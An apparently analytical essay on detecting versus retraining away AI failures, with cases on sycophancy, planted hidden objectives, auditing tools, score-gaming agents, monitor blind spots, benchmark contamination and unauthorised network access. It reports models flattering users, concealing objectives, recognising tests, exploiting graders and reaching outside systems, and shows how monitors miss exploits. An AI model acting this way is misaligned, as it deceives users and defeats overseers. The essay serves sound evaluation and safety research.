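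Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the discovery of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. But the tests could have missed a rare and important change. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the overall measure would hardly move. The reviewer considers it plausible but unlikely (roughly 3%) that the training suppressed signs of this kind.

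Small studies are a poor guide to such effects because leading companies train their models so much more. The review argues that even a tiny fraction of a leading company's reinforcement learning may exceed the total in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and nearly all of them put more samples under pressure than the accidents had. But they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, which may respond to training at a different rate from rare admissions of bad intent. Redwood Research wants OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to such admissions.

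The accidents exposed reasoning to graders that were not checking for bad behaviour, so they tested weak, unintended pressure. A deliberate penalty on a large model would apply stronger pressure. The review also points out that a model's reasoning can stop being informative even if the company never grades it. Training on answers can change how a model reasons, and a new model may learn uninformative reasoning from an older model's outputs. Developers who keep the reasoning out of the reward still have to check that it works as a held-out detector.

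## Which failures each response can reach

Most of the experiments so far began with a failure that researchers had already identified or had planted. Developers of a real system also face failures they have not noticed, and the two responses reach different unnoticed failures. A changed objective affects every output in training, whether or not anyone inspects it. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers discourages all guessing, including lucky guesses that no reader could distinguish from knowledge. But someone first has to recognise that the old objective rewards guessing.

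A detector can reveal a flaw that nobody was looking for, as the log-reading agent did when it flagged a habit spreading through a model's answers. However, it can find only failures that leave a trace in the material developers run it on, and either the detector or the person reading its output must recognise that trace as a failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

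OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a change in the objective. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's existing reward signals. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The update also made other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

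An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings have weight $w$ in the total reward, the two answers earn

$$\text{candid: } 8(1-w) + 5w = 8 - 3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 6(1-w) + 9w = 6 + 3w .$$

The flattering answer wins once the weight $w$ exceeds one third. A change that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, 7.4 to 6.6. Two such changes together raise it to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins, 7.2 to 6.8, so a team that tested each change alone would have missed the problem.

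OpenAI had several checks that might have caught the result. Its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good numbers against a few testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

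The user trial was a particularly weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had already been trained to win users' approval. If people rate flattery highly, it raises both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step fixed the objective, but both took effect much sooner than retraining could have.

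OpenAI then announced changes to both training and testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. For testing, it began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to offer some future models to volunteers first. The two statements contain no measurements of how well these plans worked.

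### Auditing models for planted flaws

Users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary conversation. Other failures may appear only in unusual situations, or asking the model about them may produce a denial. To test whether auditors can uncover such failures, researchers plant one in a model and ask the auditors to look for it without telling them what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit reward models (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They first trained it on invented documents about biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its aim. Afterwards the model also exploited biases that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had learned something close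 to a general rule of doing whatever reward models score highly. If developers had known only about the biases used in the second stage, correcting the reward for those would probably have left the others in place.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

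Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including deferring to users who are wrong and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train it not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

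| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues many passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's messages instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model must continue answers that begin with set words | 51.6% |
| Petri | The investigator reads transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
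| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to write many varied inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given only the weaker training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The stronger training explicitly penalised confessions and made the models harder to audit in general.

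Access to the models' activations helped less than it apparently had in the earlier exercise. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. People may use these tools better than a small agent does, so the results don't settle how useful such access is to them. The human teams also had the training data, which the investigator did not.

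The results for Petri show how a tool can direct an investigator's attention. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With its transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified another behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the models about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

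Sometimes one unusual tool was enough to identify a planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. Chat alone and tools that used activations rarely uncovered it. With user sampling, two of the models with this behaviour wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

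These success rates may be too high for failures that arise by accident. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave an unusually clear mark on its activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas ordinary training may spread a flaw more thinly. But a stronger investigator could do better, because in some failed runs the evidence was already there. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but investigators took it for flattery.

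### An exploit that a monitor described but did not flag

An LLM judge can make the same kind of mistake when it monitors an agent's work. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can tell an agent that cheats from one that makes honest mistakes. The agent had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, and it could edit the list.

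Suppose two agents each get six orders. The first handles three correctly and deletes the other three from its list. The second works on all six but makes mistakes in three. Both score 100%, though each did only half the work properly. To label such cases, Kezendirane replayed each run and undid any known trick. Restoring the deleted orders cuts the first agent's score to 50%. The second agent used no trick, so its score stays at 100% and the run counts as an honest failure.

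Of 60 runs by a small Llama agent, 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures. The monitors received the full record of each run and a summary of how each action had changed the list. Kezendirane tried instructions that named two forbidden actions, deleting unfinished orders and marking orders complete without evidence. Another version defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The AUC here measures how well the monitors distinguished cheating from honest failures whose scores exceeded their real progress.

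| Monitor | Instructions | Cheating flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Program with two rules | | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

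Changing the small monitor's instructions reduced missed cheating only by increasing false alarms. Gemini raised few false alarms with either version, although 14 attempts are too few for a precise comparison (the 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.80 is 0.66 to 0.93). A simple program did best because it checked directly for the two known tricks.

Kezendirane also prepared a trick that appeared in neither the program nor any instructions. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two orders from another batch to its list and completes them, it has finished four of six and scores 67%, even though it has done no more of the required work.

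Gemini flagged none of the first 5 scripted runs that used this trick, and none of 25 more in a planned replication. In the replication, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, but Gemini treated the runs as unfinished work, even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect. It did not connect the extra orders with the higher score.

The small monitor, given the record without the summary, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. But its explanations all falsely described the agent as removing required orders, when it had added optional ones. The flags could still serve as an alarm, but a reviewer who found the explanation untrue might well dismiss a correct flag. When the monitor also had the summary, it wrongly flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

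All of these runs used one scripted strategy in one artificial task, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning. A monitor that recalculated the score without the extra orders might have recognised the trick, but Kezendirane did not test this. Still, the results show that a detector may need to understand the objective as well as have a full record. Anyone who works out what the score rewards can predict this trick before an agent uses it, and prevent it by counting only the required orders.

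### How much a clean result is worth

When detectors find nothing, developers have to decide whether there was no problem or the detectors missed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in its models, meaning aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Part of the argument is that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of their behaviour.

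METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

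Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

One reason for such doubts is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement concerned how likely the alignment assessment was to reveal misalignment if it existed. The model's awareness of being tested might have reduced that likelihood. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations, and adds that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects.

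An assessment's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models it catches, determines how much a pass should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. By Bayes' rule, as in MacDermott's example, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1% if the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 7% if it catches 30%. Limited capabilities also provide reassurance, because they reduce the harm a misaligned model could do if the assessment missed it. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, unless the assessments improve.

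A detector can also miss a failure because nobody runs it on the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that contained the fourth case. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

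Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is much stronger evidence than the earlier search provided, but the wider search would still miss any failure that left none of the signs the initial scan looked for. Changing the objective would not have helped find these cases, since they were already in the records.

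### When both responses miss the same failure

The two responses can cover for each other. A detector can find a habit that the designers of an objective did not foresee, and a better objective can discourage failures that look sound in any single output. But neither helps with a flaw that nobody suspects and that leaves no recognisable trace.Two detectors may share some of their misses but not all. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of failures that each one misses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The share that escapes both is

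$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)} .$$

Suppose each detector misses 20% of failures. If the misses are independent, $\rho$ is zero and 4% of failures escape both detectors. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$, or 12%, escape both. Out of 1,000 failures, the first detector misses 200 in either case. The second catches 160 of those 200 when the misses are independent, but only 80 when they are correlated. Each detector still catches 80% of all failures in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

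Such a correlation can arise simply because both detectors miss the same kind of failure. In Kezendirane's tests, the two-rule program caught all the known tricks, and Gemini, with the instructions based on effect, caught 9 of 14. Neither flagged any of the runs with extra orders. At these rates, if 90 of 100 cases of cheating used the known tricks and 10 used extra orders, the program would miss 10 cases and Gemini about 42. If the misses were independent, about 4 cases would escape both detectors, but all 10 cases with extra orders would.

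A correction to the objective can likewise miss the flaws that a detector misses. Suppose a reward has ten flaws and a detector reveals seven. The developers correct all seven, retrain the model and run the detector again. If the corrections work and cause no new problems, the detector finds nothing, but the three flaws it cannot reveal remain. A second detector that finds 70% of flaws independently of the first would find about two of those three on average.

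In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers provided this kind of independent check. Their unease was more informative than another favourable user rating because it did not depend on users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to seek.

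## Cost, delay and adoption

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it had an acceptable earlier version to restore. A behavior that builds up over several versions takes longer to fix, since developers have to find the cause before they can correct the objective. By then they may be training the next model on the same flawed reward.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

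After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff then began checking the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. One "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

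With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise, and a second analysis showed where most of it came from. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

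$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78 .$$

The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures.

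OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond Nerdy. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers as training examples contributed. In its account, training rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, the model writes more such answers, and some become examples that a later model learns to imitate. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The evidence that reused answers spread the habit is weaker, because OpenAI did not report a test in which it removed only those answers.

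OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt as a stopgap. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who prefer to keep the creature references.

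The repair was simple once OpenAI knew what to repair, but about four months passed between the first word count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. OpenAI could tell from a word count that the habit was growing, but not which reward to change. If it had penalised the word "goblin" in November, the Nerdy reward would have remained, and the model might have started mentioning raccoons and pigeons instead. Retiring the personality without correcting the training would have left the third of mentions that came from responses without that personality.

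Slow diagnosis is more expensive when training runs overlap. If a company starts a new model every two months and needs four months to find a cause, about two more models will start training with the flaw. The company must then interrupt those runs, correct the models afterwards or release them with a stopgap.

### What a detector costs to run

OpenAI's account doesn't include the cost of the goblin repair. The running costs of detectors are better documented, at least for Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second language model of similar ability to monitor every exchange could double the cost of a service. Their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers they tested.

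The researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Building a reliable probe took more effort than running one. A simple probe that averaged its readings over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, some about a million tokens long. Training directly on long prompts solved this but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues then designed probes that did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. The one they selected missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, but 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. A developer who relies on it would therefore have to keep paying for improvements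 as attackers adapt.

False alarms can cost far more than the computing. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a failure, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 failures, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound outputs. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\% .$$

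Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. This helps explain why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the probe's alarms would be real.

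A second check on the flagged outputs helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates as the first, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. But 19 of the 100 failures would go undetected instead of 10.

Who pays for a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. If it blocks the answer, a user with a legitimate request goes without. If it sends the answer to a reviewer, the company pays for the reviewer's time. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of diagnosing a flaw and retraining, $c$ the computing cost of running the detector on one output, $a$ the share of outputs that raise an alarm, and $h$ the cost of handling an alarm. Retraining becomes the cheaper choice after

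$$N = \frac{F}{c + a\,h}$$

outputs. In the example, $a$ is about 1.1%. If each review costs $1 and computing costs almost nothing, a repair that costs $1 million pays for itself after about 92 million outputs. A service that produces 10 million outputs a day would reach that point in nine days. But if the alarm blocks answers automatically, $h$ is close to zero for the company, and the detector may remain cheaper indefinitely. The users' losses don't appear in the company's sum unless they complain or leave.

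The formula treats $F$ as a single payment, which is optimistic because a retrained model may fail its checks. In MacDermott's example of selecting models with a test, developers needed 5.6 training runs on average to get a model that passed. But a corrected reward can benefit every later model trained on it, whereas developers generally have to train a new probe for each model because a probe depends on one model's activations.

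### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Evaluations also need repair, and the people who pay for repairs are often not the people who rely on the scores. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies use coding benchmark scores to promote their models, and other companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. For a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard benchmark for both purposes.

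OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. To choose the 500, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

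By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed: the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function named exactly `get_annotation`. Others checked for fixes to problems that the description left out.

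These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

However, some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model named the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had evidently been trained on at least part of the benchmark. A higher score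 could now mean that a model had memorised more of the answers.

Even a pass achieved without cheating was weaker evidence of a usable change than it seemed. METR (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what they could do. But a buyer would have been badly misled by taking a score of 60% to mean that an agent could resolve 60% of problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

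### Replacing the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI soon had to audit that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher confirmed problems in 200 of these, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken.

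Many of the flaws were familiar, such as tests that enforced unstated details. The new benchmark repeated them because it was built the same way as the old one. Both took their tasks from the history of existing projects, where the tests had been written to check one particular change rather than to judge every possible solution.

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, changes the measure to whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. The maintainers write the tasks and grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes several checks. The model's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, which shows that they detect the problem. Another check limits which files the model may change. For some tasks, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names used in the solution, so that a correct solution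 doesn't fail because its names differ. Language models also grade qualities such as readability.

FrontierCode gives a solution a score of zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer considers essential. One task asks for a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the function could split the message in two. FrontierCode rejects this solution, which a test of the output would have accepted. The example also shows that scores now depend heavily on one maintainer's judgement of what is essential.

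Before release, each task's author tried to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and asked Devin to look for further exploits. According to Lu and colleagues' analysis, the benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. This checking is labor-intensive, judging by a rough count of the human work behind these benchmarks.

| Project | Minimum human work |
|---|---|
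| Building SWE-bench Verified | 1,699 problems × 3 reviews = 5,097 reviews |
| Auditing SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems × 6 reviews = 828 reviews |
| Auditing SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks × 5 reviews = 1,430 reviews |
| Building the first FrontierCode | 150 tasks × 40 hours = 6,000 hours |

The first FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, and Cognition replaced it in October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more essential criteria. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, so a memorised fix should be less useful.

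Cognition keeps the tasks private for the same reason. This protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited the public benchmarks. Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset. A company could publish much of this without revealing the tasks. Outside auditing may also become more common. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists a benchmark auditing initiative among Epoch AI's new projects.

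### Screening the results

The alternative is to keep a benchmark and check how each model got its score. Jain did this for the coding company Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Without access to the pass/fail results, an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web but sometimes from the copy of the project's history that came with the task.

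A leaderboard could give zero to attempts that looked up the fix, which would cut Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to about 32% (0.37 × 87.1). When Jain reran the benchmark with the later history removed and internet access restricted, the score fell only to 73.0%. If the auditor was right, Opus could apparently solve about three-quarters of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. Giving those attempts zero penalises the exploit but measures coding ability poorly. Restricting access to the history and the internet measures ability better, though it may block web pages that a programmer could legitimately consult.

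Cursor has an interest in the results because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5. But the results went against that interest, since Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Jain notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that models tried more exploits when told to work without stopping.

Epoch AI blocks network access and removes later project history when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Neither measure stops a model from using fixes it memorised in training or corrects an unfair test. FrontierCode also needs screening. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gave zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contained the solution.

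Screening takes continuing work. NIST, the US standards agency, started with "overzealous" AI reviewers, then checked their flags by hand and refined their instructions to reduce false alarms. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, revised its cheating monitor several times for the same reason and still treats its counts as lower bounds. In one AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model triggered a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

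### Do the new rules reward admitting uncertainty?

The recent coding benchmarks have adopted stricter grading, but not the deduction for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. On FrontierCode 2.0, a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and a model that admits it can't do the task and submits nothing would also fail. A model therefore doesn't lower its score by submitting a doubtful solution and presenting it as finished. These benchmarks don't test factual recall, and it is unclear whether the question-answering benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised have changed their rules.

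The same weakness affects penalties for exploits. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents perform through a command line, now requires a full record of every passing attempt on its 2.0 leaderboard and gives zero for reward hacking. An honest failure also gets zero. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly, an undetected exploit earns one point, and the screen catches a share $t$ of exploits. If a detected exploit costs $k$ points, the expected score from trying one is

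$$(1-t) - t\,k .$$

With $k = 0$, this is positive unless the screen catches every exploit. To make the exploit worse than an honest failure, $k$ must exceed $(1-t)/t$, which is 0.11 points for a screen that catches 90% of exploits and 1 point for one that catches half. A deduction would also make false alarms more serious, since an honest solution could score below zero. Terminal-Bench responds more harshly to what it classes as cheating, by removing the whole submission. That gives submitters a reason to be careful, even if the score for a single task does not.

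### What would persuade a company to retrain?

A company with a cheap detector and an expensive repair will want strong evidence before it pays for the repair. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings from a model's internals will seldom be enough alone. Suppose researchers train an extra output to report honestly what a model expects to happen, and it indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be an accident. If nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation, Redwood Research doubts that the output would persuade the relevant people to take strong action, however well theory and experiments supported the method. It has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires suspiciously when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape.

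Internal evidence can still help in less direct ways. It could lead researchers to a prompt on which the model does something plainly unacceptable, though they would have to show that they hadn't searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned. The evidence could also support one interpretation of something the model has already done, or convince employees working with the model to take more precautions. A company could also commit in advance to respond to a particular reading, perhaps through a binding contract.

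OpenAI's recent decisions fit the argument fairly well. It did not act on the first rise in goblin mentions, but did when the habit became obvious to users and staff. In arguing against SWE-bench Verified, it used a model's written reasoning, but also had models reproduce fixes that anyone could compare with the originals. But these decisions are weak tests of Redwood Research's claim, because the failures were visible in ordinary text without a probe and none involved a model that might be hiding its aims.

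One reader of the post replied that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain better to decision-makers what a suspicious probe reading means and why it is alarming. Another generally agreed, and wanted more people to work on demonstrations and outreach to organisations. Better explanations would help managers who don't understand the evidence, but not those who understand it and reasonably doubt it. An alarm with an 8% chance of being real is a poor reason to discard a model, however clearly someone explains it. A record of the probe's readings predicting misbehaviour that people later observed would be more persuasive, and Redwood Research allows that internal evidence supported this way could be enough.

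The post also suggests that developers might use a sufficiently robust detector to test and improve ways of removing misalignment. A third reader raised Mowshowitz's objection to training on detectors in reply, and asked whether any detector could be robust enough. A commitment to retrain whenever a probe crosses a threshold would have the same problem. If the company may keep adjusting the model until the reading falls, it can meet the commitment without fixing the model. The company would have to name a second, held-out detector in the commitment and specify what happens if the two disagree.
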